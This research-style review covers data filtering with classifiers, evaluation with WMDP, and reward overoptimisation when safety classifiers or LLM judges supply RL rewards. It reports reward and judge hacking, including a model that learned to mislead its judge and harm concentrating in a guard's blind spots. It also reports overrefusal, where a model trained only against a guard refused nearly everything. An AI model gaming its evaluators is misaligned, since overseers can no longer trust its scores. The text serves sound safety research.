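The Anthropic and *Deep Ignorance* teams wanted to remove dangerous knowledge, which they could measure with exam questions. Both used WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics related to weapons of mass destruction. Experts wrote the biology questions to test knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself.

An evaluation scored with an answer key does not share the filter's errors. If the filter misses a group of documents on a dangerous topic, the model learns from them and answers more questions correctly, so the miss raises the measured harm instead of hiding it.

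In Anthropic's experiment, Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for testing their filters, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. The harmless documents were its answers to ordinary science questions, and the harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions from a version trained only to be helpful. The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet classifier, which was judging text that its own model had written, had the best F1 score on these documents, at 0.96, against 0.94 for the small fine-tuned model.

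The team then trained new models on filtered data. Filtering with the small classifier alone reduced accuracy on WMDP, but adding the prompted Claude classifier as a second step raised accuracy slightly above that of a model trained on unfiltered data. The answer key exposed this failure, which the synthetic test had missed. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ from the synthetic test documents, and that a prompt may not capture a subtle definition of harm. The experiment can't show whether the shared authorship also contributed.

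With the small classifier alone, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because guessing would score 25%:

$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}=0.33$$

The filtered model answered about three fewer questions in a hundred correctly than the unfiltered model, which already scored close to chance and so had little knowledge to remove. The team chose the filter and its threshold after seeing WMDP results, so the final figure probably overstates the filter's effect somewhat. An answer key doesn't prevent this bias unless the developer sets aside some questions for the final test.

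*Deep Ignorance* tested filtering at a larger scale, on models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens. Llama 3.3 70B extracted keywords from 15,231 expert-selected papers to produce a list of 6,178 terms. The strictest filter deleted every document containing at least two of these terms. A less strict filter sent those documents to ModernBERT, a small classifier trained on the experts' selection and on Llama's labels for about 75,000 web documents.

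The strictest filter lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 35.4% on multiple-choice questions chosen to be hard to guess. In a second test, the model did not see the four options together, and the team checked which answer it assigned the highest probability. Accuracy fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, about the level of chance. The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on relevant papers. Restoring knowledge appears to be harder when a model never learned it than when the model was trained to withhold it.

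### What an answer key leaves out

A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scored 46% on the original WMDP biology questions. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the answer options. The researchers therefore removed the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly this way. Even the model trained on strictly filtered data scored 49% on those questions, which could easily have been mistaken for knowledge that survived the filtering.

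The filter and the evaluation can also share a definition of dangerous material. The papers used to build the *Deep Ignorance* filter include those the experts used to write the WMDP questions. A low WMDP score is good evidence that the filter removed that material, but weaker evidence that it removed dangerous biology the experts left out.

Harmless text lost to the filter is even harder to see. In the team's tests, the keyword list caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were targets. That share is probably much lower in an ordinary corpus, since the test sets contained unusually many targets. The list removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. ModernBERT, reviewing the same documents with a threshold of 0.5, would have removed only 0.9%. If ModernBERT was roughly right, almost nine in ten of the deleted documents were false alarms. The list includes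 "inactivated vaccine" and "memory b cells", so a page explaining how vaccines work could easily contain two listed terms.

General test scores barely changed, but those tests were unlikely to reveal this loss. The team measured harmless biology knowledge with high-school and college biology questions. They left out virology and medical genetics because questions on those subjects overlap too much with WMDP to measure harmless knowledge, so they did not test the subjects where false alarms were most likely.

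A closed-book exam doesn't measure what a model can do with a document, either. The filtered models did well on biothreat questions when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer.

Many kinds of harm can't be measured with an exam that has known correct answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. If they are right, filtering works best in the cases that are also easiest to measure without a classifier. Minder and colleagues adapted the exam format to values by comparing the probabilities their models assigned to fixed options in moral dilemmas. This method needs no grader, but it measures which option a model assigns the highest probability, not what the model would write or do.

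Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still produce a misaligned model. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that fine-tuning image generators on images that four judges had all labelled entirely safe increased unsafe output in every model tested. The judges may still have labelled the images correctly, because fine-tuning may have improved the models' general capability and realism, including for unsafe images.

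### Filtering again with the filtered model

If one round of filtering helps, a developer might repeat it. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) proposes iterative corpus curation, in which a developer trains a model on the corpus, uses it to filter the corpus, trains a new model on what remains, and repeats the process. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, though Young notes that Meta reportedly used Llama 2 to filter training data for Llama 3.

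Young proves that the process must stop, because each round can only remove documents and the corpus is finite. The same is true of any filter, even one that deletes everything. When the process stops, the model accepts every document in its own training data, but that measurement is circular. Young acknowledges that this end point guarantees consistency but not agreement with human values.

The proposal also predicts that harm shrinks quickly. If every round removes the same share $p$ of the remaining harmful documents, the share left after $n$ rounds is

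$$(1-p)^n$$

With 1,000 harmful documents and $p = 0.9$, there would be 100 left after one round, 10 after two and 1 after three. But this assumes that the documents one round misses are no harder to catch than the rest. Let $m(d)$ be the probability that any given round misses document $d$, and suppose that the rounds are otherwise independent. The share left is then the average of $m(d)^n$, and

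$$\operatorname{mean}\big(m(d)^n\big)\;\ge\;\big(\operatorname{mean}\,m(d)\big)^n$$

The two sides are equal after several rounds only if every document is equally hard to classify. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 documents use a coded insult that none of the models recognises, and each round misses about 2% of the others. The first round again leaves 100 documents. The second leaves 80 instead of 10, and further rounds remove almost nothing. Young recognises that returns may diminish, and correctly argues that a second round is still worthwhile if it catches half of what the first one missed. However, a second model trained on nearly the same data may catch far less than half.

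When errors vary between rounds, later rounds can remove harmful documents that earlier rounds missed, but they also delete more harmless text, because the procedure never restores a document. Suppose the corpus also has 9,000 harmless documents and each round wrongly flags 2% of them. If every model makes the same mistakes, the first round deletes 180 documents and later rounds delete no more. If each round makes new mistakes, five rounds delete about 865.

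Young's estimate of the cost leaves this loss out. Let $H$ be the harmful documents, $U$ the useful ones, and $B$ those that are both. If $S$ is the share of $H$ removed and $K$ the share of $U$ kept, the paper claims that for any filtered corpus

$$K\ge 1-S\,\frac{|B|}{|U|}$$

This cannot be right in general. Deleting the whole corpus gives $S = 1$ and $K = 0$, yet the formula promises that some useful text survives whenever some useful text is harmless. A safe version has to count the $F$ useful, harmless documents that the filter deletes by mistake:

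$$K\ge 1-\frac{|B|+F}{|U|}$$

Repeated filtering makes errors worse if each new model classifies text less accurately than the last. Young suggests that a model trained on clean text would recognise harmful text because it looks unusual, but harmless text can look unusual too. Filtering made Welbl and colleagues' models worse at predicting African-American English, so a filter that flagged unfamiliar text would flag more of that dialect in the next round. If the false-alarm rate for a dialect rose from 10% to 20% to 40% over three rounds, only 43 of every 100 harmless documents in that dialect would remain.

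A model might also need to see harmful text to recognise it, in which case misses would increase. Young lists this as an open question. The filtered model's higher compliance rate in *Safety Pretraining* is only an indirect reason for concern, because the experiment tested how the model answered requests, not how well it classified documents.

The developer can correct a blind spot that all the models share only by bringing in information from outside the series, such as new human labels. Young proposes that people read a random sample of the final corpus, which is much easier to inspect than a model's internal workings. If they read 300 documents and find no harmful ones, they can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the corpus is harmful. But 1% of a corpus the size of the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which has 410 million pretraining documents, would still be 4.1 million documents.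 They would also need to read a sample of the documents that the filters deleted to find the false alarms.

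## What happens to missed harm when a classifier is the reward

In reinforcement learning, the model's answers change in response to the classifier's scores, whereas the documents scored by a data filter stay the same. If the classifier that supplies the reward misses some kind of harmful answer, the model may learn to write more of them. It may also learn to refuse, since refusals get a high reward too. Experiments have found both outcomes, even with the same classifier.

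### Choosing the best score also chooses errors

The simplest way to optimise against a classifier is to have a model write $K$ answers to a prompt and keep the one with the best score. Each score is $r = q + e$, where $q$ is the answer's true quality (here, how safe it is) and $e$ is the classifier's error. An answer can score best because it is good or because the classifier overrated it. So even if the errors average zero over all answers, the chosen answer's error tends to be positive.

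Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a limit on this overstatement for panels of judges. A single classifier is a panel of one, and if its errors have a typical size $\sigma$, the limit is

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{best}}-q_{\text{best}}]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{k\le K} e_k\Big]\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the winner's error cannot exceed the largest of the $K$ errors. For the other one, take any $t>0$:

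$$e^{\,t\,\mathbb{E}[\max e_k]}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,t\max e_k}\big]\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,t e_k}\big]\;\le\;K\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives the bound $\ln K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. It is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\ln K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$. The table compares this bound with the average largest error when the errors are independent and normally distributed.

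| Answers to choose from | Bound on the overstatement | Average largest error, independent normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7σ | 1.0σ |
| 64 | 2.9σ | 2.3σ |
| 1,024 | 3.7σ | 3.2σ |

The overstatement grows slowly. Going from 64 answers to 1,024 adds less than one σ.

The bound assumes that the errors average zero and that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Errors on different answers don't need to be independent. An error that affects all answers to a prompt equally raises or lowers the reported score but doesn't change which answer scores highest.

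Reinforcement learning can violate these assumptions because each round of answers depends on the scores from earlier rounds. Afrin and Shihab show that the bound still holds only if the errors average zero, with the same σ, given everything that has happened so far. A developer who estimated σ on the original model's answers can't assume that condition holds once training has changed what the model writes.

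A safety classifier's errors on harmful answers are also far from normally distributed. Most harmful answers get roughly the right score, but a few get a score that is wrong by almost the whole scale. Suppose a model never refuses, all its answers to a harmful request are harmful, and the classifier misses 2% of them. The chance that at least one answer is missed and gets a high score is 8% with 4 answers, 73% with 64 and practically 100% with 1,024. If the model sometimes refuses, the refusals also score highly, so a missed harmful answer may not get the highest score.

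### Gao and colleagues' measurement

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimisation against a reward model continues. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by choosing the best of $n$ answers or by reinforcement learning, and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's answers.

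The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-$n$, it followed the formula

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, so $d$ grows much like the square root in the bound above. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, and larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, which moved the peak to a larger $d$. The team chose the formula using results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$.

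Selecting for random error doesn't explain the fall. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of score brings on average

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

points of real quality. With equal variances, half of any gain in score is real. The score is too optimistic, but a higher-scoring answer is still better on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the model moving towards answers unlike those the proxy learned from. A proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, for example, which stops being true once answers are long enough.

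A common safeguard penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. In these experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't give a better gold score at the same distance from the original model, although the team warns that this result may depend on the training settings.

This experiment could not detect the gold model's errors because the gold model defined the truth. The proxies also learned from the gold model's labels and shared its architecture. The team names correlation between reward models as one reason the results might not carry over to real training, where the standard is what people want.

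### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) covers methods that train a model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. These methods also improved and then got worse, so removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not pinned down. With $M$ comparisons and a limit $D$ on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

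$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;D\}}$$

If data is the limiting factor, squaring the number of comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the results closely, although a plain logarithm of $M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. They selected among answers from a fixed model and did not train one by reinforcement learning.

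*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used school mathematics, where an answer key can replace the gold model. It trained small Qwen models against fixed LLM judges, in 12 combinations of model and judge. The judges accepted more and more answers, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. Even rewarding the larger model for correct answers raised its accuracy by only 5.4 points, so there was little room for improvement. More accurate judges tended to be fooled less, but 12 combinations are too few to separate the effect of a judge's accuracy from the effect of being more capable than the model it judges.

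*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the gold model itself. The team used the open OpenAI model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen judges on its scores. With ordinary judges as the reward, the gold score showed the familiar rise and fall. Judges that reasoned before scoring produced models that the gold judge rated very highly, but when the team read the answers, they found that a small Llama model had learned to mislead the judge rather than help the user. Its answers also beat those of Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons in the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, which was judged by GPT-4.1, a model that had played no part in the training.

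A model can therefore fool a reference judge, one that scores outputs only for measurement, without ever training against it. The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's reasoning, so the reward and the reference were closely related. GPT-4.1 is more distantly related, since it comes from the same company as gpt-oss. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for this kind of manipulation but expected that later models might be capable of it.

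### The Jev training experiment

These studies measured general quality or correctness. Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find out where the remaining harm ends up when a safety classifier supplies the reward. They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for 300 steps with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). At each step, the model writes eight answers to each of 32 prompts. GRPO compares the reward $r_i$ of each answer with the rewards of the other answers to the same prompt:

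$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\operatorname{sd}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If all eight rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Harmful requests made up 40% of the prompts. The rest were borderline prompts and ordinary instructions, and the model earned a reward for not refusing these. The team compared six reward designs.

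| Design | Reward for an answer to a harmful prompt |
|---|---|
| Jev probability | 1 minus Jev's probability that the answer is harmful |
| Jev yes/no | 1 if that probability is below 0.5, otherwise 0 |
| Jev with delegation | As Jev probability, but GPT-4o-mini decides when Jev is uncertain |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 or 0, decided by GPT-4o-mini |
| Jev probability with helpfulness | As Jev probability, with an added reward for helpful answers to the other prompts |
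| WildGuard probability | 1 minus WildGuard's probability that the answer is harmful |

Two reference judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, scored the answers but never entered the reward. Suppose the model writes $N$ answers to harmful prompts, a reference judge calls $H$ of them harmful, and the reward judge confidently passes $M$ of those $H$ as safe. The study's two measures are

$$\text{share}=\frac{M}{H},\qquad \text{amount}=\frac{M}{N}=\text{share}\times\frac{H}{N}$$

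The share is the fraction of the remaining harm that lies in the reward judge's blind spot, and the amount is how often the model produces harm in that blind spot. When the share rises but the amount falls, Lee and colleagues call it concentration, because there is less harm overall but more of what remains is in the blind spot. They call a rising amount escape, because the model is producing more harm that the judge misses. Telling concentration from escape requires measuring the amount as well as the share.

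The team compared the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299. The table covers eight of the Llama runs, two for each of four designs. Qwen3Guard is the reference judge for the first three columns of figures, and gpt-oss is the reference judge for the last.

| Reward | Answers called harmful | Share | Amount | Amount (gpt-oss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14% → 18% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 0.70% → 0.44% |
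| Jev probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 13% → 32% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 1.12% → 0.72% |
| With helpfulness, run 1 | 7.7% → 3.0% | 16% → 15% | 1.25% → 0.47% | 0.45% → 0.41% |
| With helpfulness, run 2 | 13.2% → 1.7% | 11% → 28% | 1.43% → 0.47% | 0.84% → 0.45% |
| Jev yes/no, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14% → 24% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 1.42% → 1.98% |
| Jev yes/no, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10% → 30% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 1.49% → 2.16% |
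| WildGuard, run 1 | 8.8% → 0.4% | 3% → 55% | 0.27% → 0.21% | 0.95% → 2.01% |
| WildGuard, run 2 | 10.1% → 0.6% | 2% → 33% | 0.16% → 0.21% | 1.18% → 1.54% |

### Less missed harm under the probability reward

Across both models, 11 runs used Jev's probability as the reward, with or without the helpfulness term. By Qwen3Guard's labels, the amount of confidently passed harm fell in all 11, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. By gpt-oss's labels, it fell in ten.

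In the main run, the harm that Jev confidently passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54%, a factor of 2.7, while the rest of the harm fell by a factor of 3.6. The gap was wider in a second run with the same settings, where the harm that Jev confidently passed fell by a factor of only 1.3 and the rest fell by a factor of 4.5.

The models did become safer, as measured by HarmBench, a set of harmful requests with its own classifier, which played no part in the training. The original Llama model gave a harmful answer to 28.7% of the requests. Training on Jev's probability reduced this to 4.0% in one run and 15.3% in the other. With the helpfulness term, it fell to 1.7% and 3.3%. A judge also preferred these models' answers to ordinary instructions slightly more often than the original model's. Without the term, the answers became clearly less helpful.

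Training on Jev's probability reduced even the harm that Jev missed, so a classifier that is known to miss some harm can still be a useful reward. The model probably learned to refuse harmful requests in general, including those where Jev would have passed a harmful answer.

### More missed harm under a yes/no reward

With the same judge and a yes/no reward, confidently passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. Both increases were statistically significant by Qwen3Guard's labels, and gpt-oss's labels also showed increases. But HarmBench attack success fell from 28.7% to 16.3% and 16.7%, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have concluded that the reward worked.

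Part of the reason may be that a yes/no reward discards useful information. Suppose Jev gives a harmful answer a 5% probability of being harmful and a plain refusal 0.1%. Jev passes both. Under the probability reward, they get 0.95 and 0.999. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so even this small gap can push the model towards the refusal when the other rewards are similar. Under the yes/no reward, both get 1, so the reward no longer favours the refusal.

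The team did not test this explanation directly, but its measurements fit. With the yes/no reward, all eight answers earned the same reward for 92% of harmful prompts, so the model learned nothing from those prompts. With the probability reward, that happened for 70% to 75% of harmful prompts.

Equal rewards explain why the missed harm didn't fall, but not why it rose so much. In the first yes/no run, the missed harm would have risen from 2.41% to about 2.8% if training had removed all the other harm and scaled up everything else in proportion. It actually rose to 3.93%, even though most of the other harm was still there.

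The evidence against yes/no rewards is also narrow. The team tested Jev's yes/no reward only on Llama, in two runs. With GPT-4o-mini's yes/no verdicts as the reward, the amount rose in both Llama runs, but not significantly, and fell slightly in both Qwen runs. In a later breakdown of the Llama results, the increase was significant only for medical and mental-health prompts, and only by Qwen3Guard's labels.

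### WildGuard as the reward

The two reference judges' labels differ most for the models trained with WildGuard. By Qwen3Guard's labels, these were the safest models in the table, with harmful answers down to 0.4% and 0.6% and almost no change in the amount of harm that WildGuard confidently passed. By gpt-oss's labels, that amount rose significantly in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01%, and less clearly in the other. Of the 310 later answers that account for most of the significant rise, Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 unsafe.

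No person checked these answers, so gpt-oss could have flagged harmless ones. But both WildGuard-trained models also scored worse than the original Llama model on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests with its own grader (0.046 and 0.031, against 0.018). HarmBench attack success, however, fell to 4.0% and 6.3%. If gpt-oss's labels are correct, a developer who trained with one guard model and checked with another would have missed the harmful answers.

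### What the human audit found

The team's human audit covered 200 answers from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used Jev's probability. The team deliberately included many answers on which the judges disagreed.

| Judges' verdicts | Answers in the sample | Harmful according to the final human label |
|---|---|---|
| Jev and Qwen3Guard both call it safe | 98 | 0.1% (adjusted for the sampling) |
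| Jev confidently passes it, Qwen3Guard flags it | 60 | 13.3% |
| Jev is uncertain | 40 | 22.5% |
| Jev confidently flags it | 2 | not reported |

Qwen3Guard labelled 18 of the 60 disputed answers unsafe and the other 42 controversial. According to the final human label, only 13.3% of the 60 were harmful, so counting them all as missed harm overstates the missed harm by a factor of 7.5. Only the unsafe label counts towards the share and the amount, and 11.1% of the 18 answers with that label were harmful, so counting all 18 overstates it ninefold. The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 13.3% runs from 5.0% to 23.3%.

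The reference judge, Qwen3Guard, also missed harm. In their final labels, the annotators marked ten confidently passed answers as harmful, and Qwen3Guard had called only two of those unsafe. Two others came from the group that both judges called safe. Because that group is so large, harm that both judges missed may have been about as common as harm that Jev missed and Qwen3Guard called unsafe, at roughly one answer in a thousand each. Each estimate rests on only two answers, so either could easily be several times too high or too low.

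Stronger judges did little better on these ten answers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one, the same one, and GPT-4o-mini caught none. But GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of the nine harmful answers on which Jev was uncertain. Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge can therefore help, but it can't catch harm that Jev confidently passes, because those answers never reach the stronger judge.

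The frontier judges overlooked nine answers labeled harmful, but none was clearly harmful. The two annotators agreed poorly and never both called any of these answers harmful. When they disagreed, the final label followed one designated annotator. If an answer counted as harmful when either annotator said so, a third of the disputed passes would be harmful instead of 13.3%, and the overstatement would be threefold.

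### How much of the concentration is real

The reference judge's false alarms can also make missed harm look more concentrated after training, even when the reward judge's miss rate hasn't changed. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 90 of them harmful, and the reward judge misses one in ten of the harmful ones, or 9. The reference judge correctly flags all 90 but also wrongly flags 10 harmless answers, which the reward judge correctly passes. The reward judge has therefore passed 19 of the 100 flagged answers, or 19%. Training then reduces the harmful answers to 20. The reward judge still misses one in ten, or 2, and the reference judge still wrongly flags 10 harmless answers, so the share rises to 12 out of 30, or 40%.

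Something like this may have happened in the Jev runs, since most of the flagged passes in the audit were harmless according to the final label. Requiring both reference judges to call an answer harmful should remove many false alarms. By that stricter standard, the share rose in only 6 of the 11 probability-reward runs, and in the main run it fell from 4.6% to 3.3%, though the smaller counts make these results noisier. Across all four ways of combining the judges, the share rose in 37 of 44 comparisons, but those comparisons overlap heavily.

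The audit can't answer the question because it covers only the end of training. It also includes no answers from the yes/no or WildGuard runs, so no human labels support the two reports of escape. Both reference judges and HarmBench provide strong evidence that harm fell under the probability reward. It is plausible that the remaining harm collected in Jev's blind spot, because the reward penalises that harm least, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

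### Other guard models as rewards

Alibaba's Qwen team trained a small Qwen model with Qwen3Guard as the reward and used other judges to score the result. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares two rewards. The first was 1 if Qwen3Guard classified both the model's reasoning and its answer as safe, and 0 otherwise. The second added a helpfulness score and penalised unsafe answers and refusals. The figures below are for the model answering without a separate reasoning phase.

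| Reward | Safe according to a large Qwen model | Safe according to WildGuard | Refusals according to WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3Guard only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3Guard with helpfulness | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

With Qwen3Guard as the only reward, the model learned to refuse almost everything, which left hardly any harm for a classifier to miss but made the model nearly useless. Adding the helpfulness score fixed the refusals, but the two judges then gave different estimates of the remaining harm. WildGuard labeled 1.9% of the answers unsafe, and the large Qwen model labeled 13.5% unsafe, about seven times as many. For the original model, the ratio was only 1.5.

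The large Qwen model may apply a stricter definition of harm. But the gap could also be growing because WildGuard misses some of the same harm as Qwen3Guard. Lee and colleagues used the same two guard models in opposite roles, and Qwen3Guard found little of the harm that gpt-oss flagged. In the Qwen experiment, the judge that flagged more remaining harm came from Qwen3Guard's developer. A shared base model is therefore not always the most important connection between two models. Without human labels, we can't treat either judge's figure as correct.

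Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, studied a model whose answers pass through a filter before they reach the user. Training such a model to get past the filter tends to push its answers to just below the filter's threshold, where the classifier is least reliable. Their method, Boundary Guidance, therefore rewards answers for being far from the threshold in either direction:

$$R=u+|t-0.5|$$

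Here $u$ is a helpfulness score and $t$ is Llama Guard 2's estimate of the probability that the answer is unsafe. A clearly safe answer earns the bonus, and so does a clearly unsafe one, because the filter can easily block it.

Llama Guard 2 supplied the reward and also served as the filter, but GPT-4.1 scored the answers that users would see. On its scale from 0 to 3, average harmfulness fell in all four models tested, for example from 0.19 to 0.04 in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. For versions trained without the helpfulness score, the team repeated the evaluation with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Harmfulness fell in every model under both judges. For the 7-billion-parameter model, however, helpfulness was almost unchanged in GPT-4.1's scores but fell in Gemini's. The second judge's scores therefore supported the safety result but weakened the claim that the models became safer without becoming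 less helpful.

When Llama Guard 2 confidently passes a harmful answer, that answer earns the same bonus as a safe one. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that the method could produce more of the harm that the classifier confidently misses. Lower average harmfulness is evidence against a large increase, but unlike Lee and colleagues, they didn't measure confidently missed harm separately.

One variant made the models more harmful. It rewarded clearly unsafe answers to prompts that a classifier had identified as harmful, on the theory that the filter would catch those answers. For the largest model, the filter blocked 305 answers instead of 33, but average harmfulness after filtering still rose from 0.14 to 0.27.

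## Whether a panel of judges removes shared errors

WildGuard and a large Qwen model gave very different estimates of the harm left in Alibaba's trained model, and without human labels nobody could say which was closer. An obvious next step is to have more judges vote, in a group that developers call a panel or a jury. A vote corrects a mistake that only one or two judges make, but if most of them make the same mistake, the vote keeps it and their agreement makes the wrong verdict look more trustworthy.

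### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose an odd number of judges, $k$, answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability $p$, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

$$P_k=\sum_{m=(k+1)/2}^{k}\binom{k}{m}\,p^m(1-p)^{k-m}$$

If $p$ is above one half, this probability rises as the panel grows and approaches 1. If each judge is right 68% of the time, the majority of a three-judge panel is right 76% of the time, rising to 87% with nine judges and about 97% with 25.

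If $p$ is below one half, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong. $p$ can be that low on some texts even if the judges are good on average. A judge that is right on 90% of all texts may be right on only 10% of those that use a coded insult, and on those texts a majority of nine such judges would almost never be right.

The theorem also requires independent errors, meaning that knowing one judge got a text wrong doesn't help predict whether another did. Nine copies of one judge all make the same errors, so their majority is right 68% of the time, as often as a single copy.

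### The effective number of judges

Real panels fall somewhere between nine copies and nine independent judges. The effective number of judges measures where. Let $e_j$ be 1 if judge $j$ gets a text wrong and 0 otherwise, and suppose that each $e_j$ has the same variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\bar\rho$ be the mean correlation between the errors of two judges, taken over all pairs. (For yes-or-no errors, this correlation is the phi coefficient used earlier for pairs of classifiers.) The variance of the panel's average error is

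$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_j e_j\Big)=\frac{k\sigma^2+k(k-1)\bar\rho\,\sigma^2}{k^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big(1+(k-1)\bar\rho\big)$$

A panel of $n$ independent judges would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective number:

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{1}{\bar\rho}\quad\text{as } k\to\infty$$

If the judges' errors are uncorrelated, a panel of $k$ counts as $k$ independent judges. With a correlation of 0.4, nine judges are equivalent to 2.1 independent ones, a hundred are equivalent to 2.5, and no panel can exceed 2.5. These figures come from a standard formula in survey statistics for how much averaging reduces the variance of a result. The formula uses only the correlation between pairs of judges, so it doesn't determine how often all of them fail together.

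### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine language models from seven families: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The main task was language inference, in which the judge decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the label most of them chose counted as correct.

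On 1,000 items from the MNLI dataset, the mean correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Five judges already gave 1.96, and adding more judges with the same mean correlation could not raise the number above about 2.6. Kohli repeated the test on two related datasets and on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers. The last column shows the panel's estimated score if its members had kept their individual error patterns but erred independently.

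| Dataset | Effective number | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. Any rule that picks one of the nine votes must fail on those 51 items, so no such rule could score above 94.9%. The judges all gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. They were wrong on the other 29, and a developer would be least likely to check unanimous verdicts.

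Using judges from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 for pairs of judges from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the effective number of judges fell to 1.93. Seven judges with the original correlation would have had an effective number of 2.09, so the best judges' errors overlapped more than average.

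Combining the votes in more sophisticated ways did not help much either. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and using a statistical method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes. Across the four datasets, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted if the judges' errors were independent.

### Ambiguous items and the choice of task

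Some of these errors may reflect disagreement among the annotators rather than mistakes by the judges. If 45 out of 100 people disagree with the majority, a judge that agrees with the 45 is counted as wrong, and nine judges that do so are counted as making nine correlated mistakes. Kohli therefore repeated the calculation on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and the effective number rose only to 2.67.

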